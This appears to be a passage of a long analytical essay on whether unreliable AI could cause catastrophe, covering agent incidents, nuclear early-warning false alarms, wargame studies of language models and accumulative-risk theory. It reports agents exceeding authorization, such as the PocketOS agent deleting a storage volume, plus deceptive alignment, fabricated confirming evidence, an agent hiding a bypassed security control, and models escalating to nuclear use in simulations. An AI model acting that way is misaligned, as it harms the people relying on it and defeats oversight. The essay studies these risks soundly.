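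This concession carries more weight because it comes from people sceptical of the industry's claims. Nobody can now assume that AI systems can't sustain a long piece of work, at least in software. But these systems still hallucinate, and Google's project provides no evidence on whether AI could mine metals or build power plants without people.

The strongest objection to the incompetence argument is that an agent can be skilled without being obedient. The PocketOS agent had the skill to delete a storage volume that nobody had asked it to touch. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authorization about equally often at low and high reasoning effort. A takeover would require skill but not obedience, so an agent's failure to follow instructions is poor evidence that it is harmless. Fabrication is better evidence, because an agent that acts on invented facts will tend to plan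 badly.

Defenders can reply that a system must pass tests before anyone trusts it. But Yue's agent handled a practice inbox for weeks before it failed on the real one. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use AI to detect deception, and safeguards outside the model add further protection.

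Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets and persuade people to do what it wanted. This objection is a serious problem for Richards and colleagues, who grant that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't affect the incompetence argument, which concerns systems that lack those abilities.

Incompetence makes a deliberate takeover less likely but accidents more likely. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that AI could accidentally contribute to the deaths of "potentially even millions" of people, for instance if someone built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system. They write that flawed systems are more likely to do this than superintelligent ones.

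### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, and their wider argument does not depend on AI remaining weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece to their essay, calls it "strange" that interest in the essay grew after people found GPT-5 disappointing. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. They expect several ordinary processes to contain AI accidents.

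**Slow adoption.** An AI system can cause an accident in a hospital or power station only after someone has installed it there, and "AI as Normal Technology" finds that organisations are slow to do this where errors could do serious harm. A related earlier paper, "Against Predictive Optimization", lists about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting it.

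**Liability and regulation.** Proponents of this view give the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the organisations that develop and deploy AI. A company that can pass the cost of its accidents on to others has little reason to be careful, so regulators should make it pay, inspect it, or require it to publish safety information. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and led the industry in safety, whereas Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety contributed to commercial success, but a handful of companies is too small a sample to establish this. The example also depends on regulators' power to take a licence away, and a general-purpose chatbot needs no such licence in the United States.

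One engineering control is "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires. Another is a circuit breaker, which stops a process that passes a set limit, as stock exchanges now do following the 2010 "Flash Crash", to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. Designers can also make actions reversible. These measures fit the recorded incidents well. For instance, a token limited to managing web addresses would have stopped the PocketOS agent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because people who face constant requests tend to approve them without looking.

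Resilience, following Marchant and Stevens, is a system's capacity to deal with harm. It includes preparing so that accidents do less damage, for example through incident reporting, early warnings, whistleblower protection and a variety of AI suppliers. Variety helps because a weakness in one model can affect every product that uses it.

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis. They also accept that one agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, though they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident. Their optimism therefore depends on AI not being used in some roles and on no single system becoming dominant.

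Critics often dispute the essay's claims about the speed of adoption. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but their evidence is mostly about systems that institutions buy and test. A lawyer or patient with a chatbot account doesn't need an institution's approval, and in the Mississippi case fabrications entered a federal judge's order through one law clerk. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an appeals court intervened in that case, and that a hospital would still test an agent before connecting it to infusion pumps. This answer is persuasive for equipment, but less so for medical advice that people seek at home.

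Another weakness is that some harms are hard to trace to a product, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of transport and social media shows. After a car crash, investigators can usually identify the faulty product, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is much harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that market forces were insufficient there and regulators were slow. A deleted database can be traced much as a car crash can, even if the companies involved argue over their shares of the blame. Harm from a bad medical answer in a private conversation is harder to trace, as with social media, because few people can prove what the answer caused. Liability should therefore work better against ignored instructions than against much of the harm from fabrication.

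Some critics reject the whole comparison with earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens considers technical progress on alignment urgent, while Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people can stay in control of AI without any technical breakthrough. The incidents so far give Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since separate databases, access tokens with narrower permissions, and backups are all old ideas that limit the damage when an agent ignores its instructions. But these measures don't make the agent more likely to follow its instructions.

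*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, answers another critic, the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees that AI's effect on jobs is slow. But he thinks AI's risks are abnormal because new capabilities emerge that even developers did not foresee, and that this justifies exceptional measures such as blocking the sale of dangerous models. The paper replies that such measures restrict companies over harms that have not yet happened, and would delay the wide availability of similar models by only a few months.

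They acknowledge that attackers, the subject of most of this exchange, don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument about slow adoption still applies to accidents, which require deployment. Their argument about resilience looks weaker than it did in 2025, because resilience can't contain accidents unless someone pays for it. They call the government's record on it "underwhelming" and say that many schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended against cyberattacks.

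Some people also argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or gullibility, so reducing those failings would also reduce any existential risk. This fits much of the recorded harm, since most of the lawyers who filed invented cases could have looked them up. Swoboda and colleagues object that almost any accident with a technology involves some human failing, so the claim is true but uninformative. Working out which failings matter most may also require studying the worst scenarios, which the argument is supposed to make unnecessary.

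### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many who regard AI's errors as ordinary harms also complain that extinction gets too much attention. Fortune reported in May 2023 that some people feared talk of superhuman machines was distracting from safeguards on products already in use. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that Hinton had not spoken out while he was at Google, especially after Gebru's removal in 2020. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public debates risk, discusses an editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". This dispute is about priorities, so the critics could be right about distraction even if AI does pose an existential risk.

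Richards and colleagues give the fullest version of the complaint. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, multiplying that loss by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so even a very unlikely extinction outranks every ordinary harm. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of hell makes it rational to believe in God. They accept continued research on extinction but oppose making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

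Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems.

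The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. The reconstruction raises the questions of whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, usually played risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist, since work to remove bias from training data may do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

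Much of the paper's evidence consists of examples, and one of these is now weaker because California enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk, the year after that veto. The law doesn't prove that catastrophic risk distracted the state from present harms, because California had already passed laws on those. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023 and so has a position in this debate.

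Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every study asked for all three ratings.

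The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
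| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses, some of which would appear to be confirmed by chance. Only one result in the table suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This fall did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants. The unadjusted p-value there, 0.45, implies that the effect was between roughly −0.2 and +0.4 points, so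 a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. But a person can worry about both dangers at once, while a legislature can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Testing for such an effect would require records of grants, hearings and regulators' staffing from before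 and after 2023, when warnings of extinction became prominent.

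## The view that one error in a critical system could cause a catastrophe

Lemkin and Crane got their data back because copies existed and they had time to look for them. A leader who receives warning of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Some people therefore think a single fabrication or ignored instruction in a nuclear command system could kill millions of people, even if the AI were no more capable than today's.

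### Marcus's argument from access

Gary Marcus's 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* called this danger "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, worried about this rather than superintelligent machines, which he did not expect soon. He argued that the danger depends on how many people use the software and what it can access. He noted that people of ordinary intelligence have done great damage throughout history when they had enough power, and wrote that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world".

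This is a good answer to the claim that clumsy systems can't be dangerous, because one mistake may be enough to cause an accident.

Marcus also makes a separate argument about criminals. His essay suggests that AI might lead to nuclear war through terrorism, aided by language models and perhaps by mass propaganda. In a June 2023 Taipei Times interview, he imagined people using AI to manipulate markets, the victims wrongly blaming Russia, and the conflict escalating. In both scenarios the AI does what its users want, so a more reliable model might do more harm. Only his argument about access concerns unreliability, and in 2023 he supported it with an analogy and did not explain how a model's mistake would start a war.

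Marcus also said in the interview that poorly controlled AI posed many risks, but "maybe not literally existential" ones. He had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the later statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two years later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction to about 3%. He had previously thought it vanishingly unlikely, because people are resourceful and live all over the planet. He changed his mind because he feared that a very powerful and reckless person (he named Elon Musk) might spread an AI that nobody could properly control.

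By February 2026, Marcus was applying the argument about error to weapons. He wrote *Code Red for Humanity?* (2026) while the US Department of War was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude. "One hallucination could ruin your whole planet", he warned. The post still doesn't explain how a hallucination would lead to such a catastrophe.

### Why small faults sometimes become disasters

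In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents no matter how careful their staff are, because their parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled.

Interaction is complex when parts of a system affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also misread another instrument and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

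A system is tightly coupled when each step quickly triggers the next, leaving no slack to pause or try something else. Perrow considered universities complex but loosely coupled, so problems in one department can last for months without doing much harm elsewhere. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so an unforeseen combination of small faults can spread before anyone understands it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, although they may be rare. He also warned that extra safeguards can backfire, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. The PocketOS deletion was a small example of both complexity and tight coupling, because a token meant for another purpose let the agent delete the live database within seconds.

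A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a more hopeful view by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power. They argued that good organisation can make up for difficult technology, a view known as high reliability theory. The organisations they studied did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Their leaders put safety first, and the organisations had backup staff and equipment, trained constantly, and let junior people stop an operation that looked wrong.

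Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because there had never been an accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found many more close calls in the records than high reliability theory would predict. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. The operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Commanders realised the report was false when there was no explosion.

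Some of the dangers came from the safeguards. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the base meant an attack or just a broken link. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station, the sudden loss of contact with both would have looked very much like an attack.

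Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better. La Porte objected in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his own group had observed only a few unusual organisations, and that Sagan had turned those observations into a general promise of safety. The history can't fully settle the dispute, because each close call is evidence both that something went wrong and that something else prevented a disaster. But Sagan's cases show that warning systems and safeguards have interacted in ways nobody planned, and a language model would add another part whose errors are hard to predict.

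### One invented missile

Suppose a nuclear-armed state uses a language model to summarise satellite and radar reports for the officers on duty. One night the sensors record nothing unusual, but the summary reports a missile launch and gives a time and location. This is the same kind of fabrication as an invented court case. It would lead to deaths only if several other things also went wrong. Two past false alarms indicate how far such an error might get.

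On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, and so did the president's aircraft for commanding a nuclear war, without him on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

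On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the false alarm. Much of this story depends on Petrov's own account.

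| What must happen for the error to cause a war | 1979 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| A false report of an attack reaches the officers on duty | Yes, from exercise data | Yes, from sunlight on clouds |
| The officers accept it | No, other sensors showed nothing | No, Petrov doubted it |
| Senior commanders and the leader believe it | The alarm ended first | The alarm ended first |
| The leader orders a launch before any missile lands | Not reached | Not reached |
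| Crews carry out the order and the other side retaliates | Not reached | Not reached |

False warnings of nuclear attack don't require AI, and in both cases people stopped the error at the second step. Petrov noticed that the attack made no military sense. The exercise data of 1979 looked realistic, because people had designed it to, and officers exposed it by checking other sensors. A language model could weaken the first kind of check more than the second, because an attack it invented might well look like the attacks described in textbooks.

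That check works only if officers have a separate way to read the sensors. Suppose they miss one false report in 100 when they check the satellite data, and one in 100 when they check the radar data. If the two failures are independent, one false report in 10,000 passes both checks. But if the same model summarises both sets of data and repeats its invention in the second summary, the radar check adds nothing and one in 100 still gets through. Asking the model to confirm the launch could be even worse, because it may invent supporting evidence. In the Avianca case, ChatGPT gave lawyers the text of court decisions it had invented.

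AI could also prevent false alarms. The writer Tom Nichols, whom Marcus quotes in his 2025 post, calls it "spectacularly dangerous" to let AI share the burden of nuclear decisions, but he accepts that it might help sort data quickly and distinguish a real attack from an error. A program that recognised sunlight on clouds would have helped Petrov. A warning system with AI could therefore be safer even if the AI sometimes reported a missile that did not exist, provided that it removed more false alarms than it added and officers could still see the original data.

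### What armed forces use these models for

There appears to be no public evidence that any state uses a language model to summarise early-warning data. The nearest statement is from Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who said in October that AI was spreading into early-warning systems, information gathering and reconnaissance, and that the margin for human judgment was narrowing, "including in the nuclear domain", according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026). But "AI" includes image recognition and other software that doesn't write text, so his remark does not establish that language models are involved.

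Armed forces use language models for other serious work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American government's uses of Claude. The Pentagon has also launched a general AI platform that started with a version of Google's Gemini. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) reports that the defence secretary's examples of how AI could help ranged from drafting letters to analysing drone footage.

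Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He wrote that the best current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, although he thinks the weapons may eventually be critical to national defence. His statement is more credible because companies rarely volunteer that their product is too unreliable for a customer who wants it. But it is one executive's judgement, published without test results during a contract dispute. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The department wanted permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

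Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, proposes banning generative AI from controlling any weapon, whether or not a person is involved, until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable to advise the people who choose targets. Often the only difference is that a person reviews the output, and that person is prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement.

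Khlaaf's conclusion holds only if the reviewer catches few of the model's errors. Suppose a model wrongly identifies 5% of targets. A reviewer who catches nine errors in ten reduces that to 0.5%, while one who catches three in ten leaves it at 3.5%. Nobody has published what share of errors military staff catch under pressure. Experience with court filings is not encouraging, since some lawyers did not check their citations even though they had days to do so.

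### Whether human control of the launch is enough

An obvious objection to the scenario is that no language model can launch a nuclear weapon. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use these weapons. India repeated the principle at the UN in October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). An AI cannot be Marcus's "idiot with the nuclear codes" as long as states keep these promises.

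The usual reply is that a person can hold the authority to launch and still depend on a machine for the facts. Daryl Kimball makes this case in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He argues that AI could shorten the time for judgement and give commanders a list of options that leaves out creative ways to avoid a war. Leaders under stress may also trust a confident answer that is wrong. He thinks the promise of human control is necessary but not enough, because states have no agreed definition of it and no way to hold each other to it. Diplomacy has made little progress. WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that at a conference in December, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, 75 countries that have renounced nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear weapons.

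The reply answers the objection as stated. Petrov had no authority to launch anything either, but his report affected what his superiors believed. Still, bad advice would not necessarily lead to a launch. A president would normally hear from several advisers, and the officers in 1979 did not simply trust their screens.

Researchers have tested what language models do when they make or recommend nuclear decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, with actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (the smaller kind meant for battlefields) or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in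 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Marcus repeats a press report that the models went for "the nuclear option" in 95% of cases. Payne's 95% figure is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert without using a weapon. The rates at which the models actually used nuclear weapons are still alarming.

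In Payne's game, the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one and told only that model that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the program replaced each with all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. In the game, at least, an error was most dangerous when the players had already escalated and had little room left, as Perrow's idea of tight coupling would predict.

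However, Payne wrote these accidents into the rules, so they don't indicate how often a model would cause one on its own. The models were also playing leaders with assigned personalities in a competitive game, which doesn't closely resemble an officer asking for a summary. Deadlines changed their behaviour greatly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, although the scenarios differed in other ways too.

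Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of which concerned escalation in a crisis. They also varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the question. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

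In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats, and each model recommended actual use in less than 2% of its answers. The models were far more restrained than those in Payne's games. The two studies used different models and rules, so the difference can't be attributed to any single cause, but it suggests that results from one simulated crisis are a poor guide to another.

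The answers were also unstable. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of these questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which should not change a sound adviser's recommendation. A staff officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that the next might differ. Asking several times would expose the problem but take longer. Consistent advice isn't necessarily safe either, because Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

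Neither study had people answer the same questions, so neither can show that models are more dangerous than human advisers. Both cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China, but that exercise had no nuclear options. The experiment most relevant to the scenario would give officers a false summary and measure how often they pass it on. Jensen and colleagues list how people and models interact in such settings as a topic for future research.

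### How likely and how bad it would be

The beginning of the chain is well documented. Language models fabricate content, armed forces use them for analysis, and warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. People also sometimes accept a model's fabrications without checking them, though the evidence for this comes from offices and courts, not command centres. The rest is conjecture, because no public evidence establishes that officers receive sensor data through a language model, that its summaries would replace the original data, or that a leader would order a launch because of such a summary. The last step is the least likely in peacetime, when a sudden attack would make little sense. It is more plausible in a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and may think they would lose their own missiles if they waited.

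This also means that governments can keep an AI error from causing a catastrophe without making AI more reliable. Officers could keep direct access to the sensors, and states could give up plans that depend on launching before enemy missiles land. Kimball recommends moving away from such plans, and India has long sponsored UN resolutions on taking weapons off high alert. In Perrow's terms, these changes loosen the coupling, so a false report would cause a short crisis and an investigation.

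If the chain of events did end in nuclear war, the result would be a global catastrophe by any definition based on size. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, as soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. The estimate depends heavily on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute. Such a war might still not count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, because a false summary does not clearly fit any kind of conduct the law lists.

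It is much less certain that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. Even on Xia and colleagues' estimate, billions of people would survive, and the catastrophe would be existential only if they and their descendants could never rebuild. Marcus wrote in 2023 that people might not "literally be 'wiped from the earth'". In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. That figure includes wars started deliberately and wars started by ordinary human or mechanical error, so a fabricated warning could account for only part of it, unless AI makes nuclear war considerably more likely than Ord assumed.

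## The view that many small harms can add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks AI could cause an existential catastrophe even without a single event that historians could date and name as the cause, such as a false warning that starts a nuclear war. AI could do moderate damage of many kinds for years, until society was too weak to withstand a shock it would once have survived.

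### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk as "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". Together they wear down society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which society can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. She contrasts accumulative risk with decisive risk, such as the usual scenario of a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal.

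| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing local damage |
| Spread | Reaches nearly every part of society | Follows the links between particular institutions |
| Course | Escalates quickly in one direction | Builds up gradually, with partial recoveries |

To explain how small disruptions could end in collapse, she borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other:

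1. **Perturbation.** Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. **Spread through networks.** The effects reach whatever depends on it, as the failure of one power station can spread through an electrical grid.
3. **Cascade.** The effects grow as they spread. In an error cascade, other systems build on one AI's wrong output and amplify the mistake. In a feedback loop, the effects return to their source and strengthen it.
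4. **Abrupt transition.** Beyond a critical threshold, one more small disturbance changes the whole system, as glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In the scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and democracies spy on their citizens much as authoritarian states do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.

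Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. Years of propaganda have taught people to distrust each other, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh thinks recovery would then be extremely difficult, and irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

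Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere in the paper that a "modest perturbation" could set off the final collapse. But a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest, and it would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the collapse is due to the damage of the preceding years. She offers it as an illustration and gives no probability.

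### What unreliability would have to do

Unreliability is not one of the threats in MISTER. The false content in the scenario comes mostly from people who use AI to deceive others, so the AI is doing what its users want. Errors by AI systems don't start the catastrophe. They become important only after the blackout, when the crisis exposes previously minor faults and spreads them to healthcare and communications, which makes the catastrophe worse.

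Two parts of Kasirzadeh's theory leave more room for unreliability. Fabrications could start error cascades, and they could add to what she calls epistemic insecurity, in which people lose their shared ways of verifying information. An argument that unreliability itself could build up to a catastrophe would need four steps:

1. Models put false statements and unauthorised changes into records, advice and software that other people rely on.
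2. People fail to correct enough of them, so the damage builds up.
3. The damage weakens the means of correction, such as expertise, records and courts, so later errors last longer.
4. A shock then does harm that society can no longer repair.

The cases in courts, government reports and scientific papers establish the first step. They are weaker evidence for the second, because cases become known only after someone catches the error. The third step matters most, because without it there is much ordinary harm but no threshold.

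A hypothetical calculation illustrates this. Suppose that unreliable AI adds 1 arbitrary unit of damage a year, and that people repair (25 − D)% of the uncorrected damage each year, where D is its current level. The share they repair then falls as the damage grows.

| Uncorrected damage | Share repaired in a year | Amount repaired | Result if AI adds 1 unit a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1.00 | Stays at 5 |
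| 15 | 10% | 1.50 | Falls back towards 5 |
| 20 | 5% | 1.00 | Stays at 20 unless something disturbs it |
| 21 | 4% | 0.84 | Keeps growing |

A shock that raises the damage from 5 to 15 does no permanent harm, but after one that raises it to 21, the damage keeps growing. If AI adds 1.6 units a year, the damage keeps growing even without a shock, because people can never repair more than about 1.56 units a year. But if people always repair 20% of the damage each year, there is no threshold, and the damage settles at five times what AI adds each year.

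The argument therefore depends on whether unreliable AI makes people worse at finding and fixing errors. That effect is more plausible when AI fabricates content than when it ignores instructions. If an agent deletes a database, the owner usually notices at once and may buy better backups, which would make the next deletion less harmful. An agent that bypasses a security control and reports that all is well would fit the argument better.

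### Subtle falsehoods

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe "careless speech", which might weaken shared knowledge in this way. It consists of answers to factual questions that look authoritative but contain errors or inventions, omit vital context, present one school of thought as the only one, hide uncertainty or misreport their sources. It does not require an intent to deceive. The category is broader than fabrication because it includes one-sided answers in which every sentence is true.

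In December 2023, for example, someone asked Bing's chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. He never had been, but the chatbot invented a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump. Anyone who opened the link could discover the mistake. Wachter and colleagues worry more about errors that only an expert would notice, because people may repeat them in research and teaching, and developers may then train new models on the results. They also expect accounts of history to become more uniform, since models tend to reproduce whatever their training text says most often.

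This is a reasoned prediction, and they acknowledge that such harms are hard to measure. The recent increase in invented references in scientific papers is consistent with it, but those are the easy errors to find. They do not argue that careless speech could end civilisation, and they list companies' warnings about "existential risks" among the things that lead people to overestimate language models. Using careless speech to support an accumulative existential risk goes well beyond their claims.

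### Knowledge collapse

People might also lose the ability to catch errors because they stop learning. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a mathematical model of how this could happen. An investor, for instance, needs general knowledge about shares and bonds, and specific knowledge about her own income and tolerance for risk. The model rests on these assumptions:

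- Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge.
- The effort of learning produces both kinds together.
- People make that effort for the specific knowledge, and what they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others.
- AI agents supply specific advice but no new general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

If X is the precision of a community's general knowledge, its value in the next period is

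X(next) = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(X + λE)],

where E is the community's total learning effort, λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Better advice from AI gives people less reason to learn, so E falls, and X falls with it. Learning then becomes less rewarding, because specific knowledge is worth less to people who don't understand the subject.

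Whether this spiral reaches zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about 34%.

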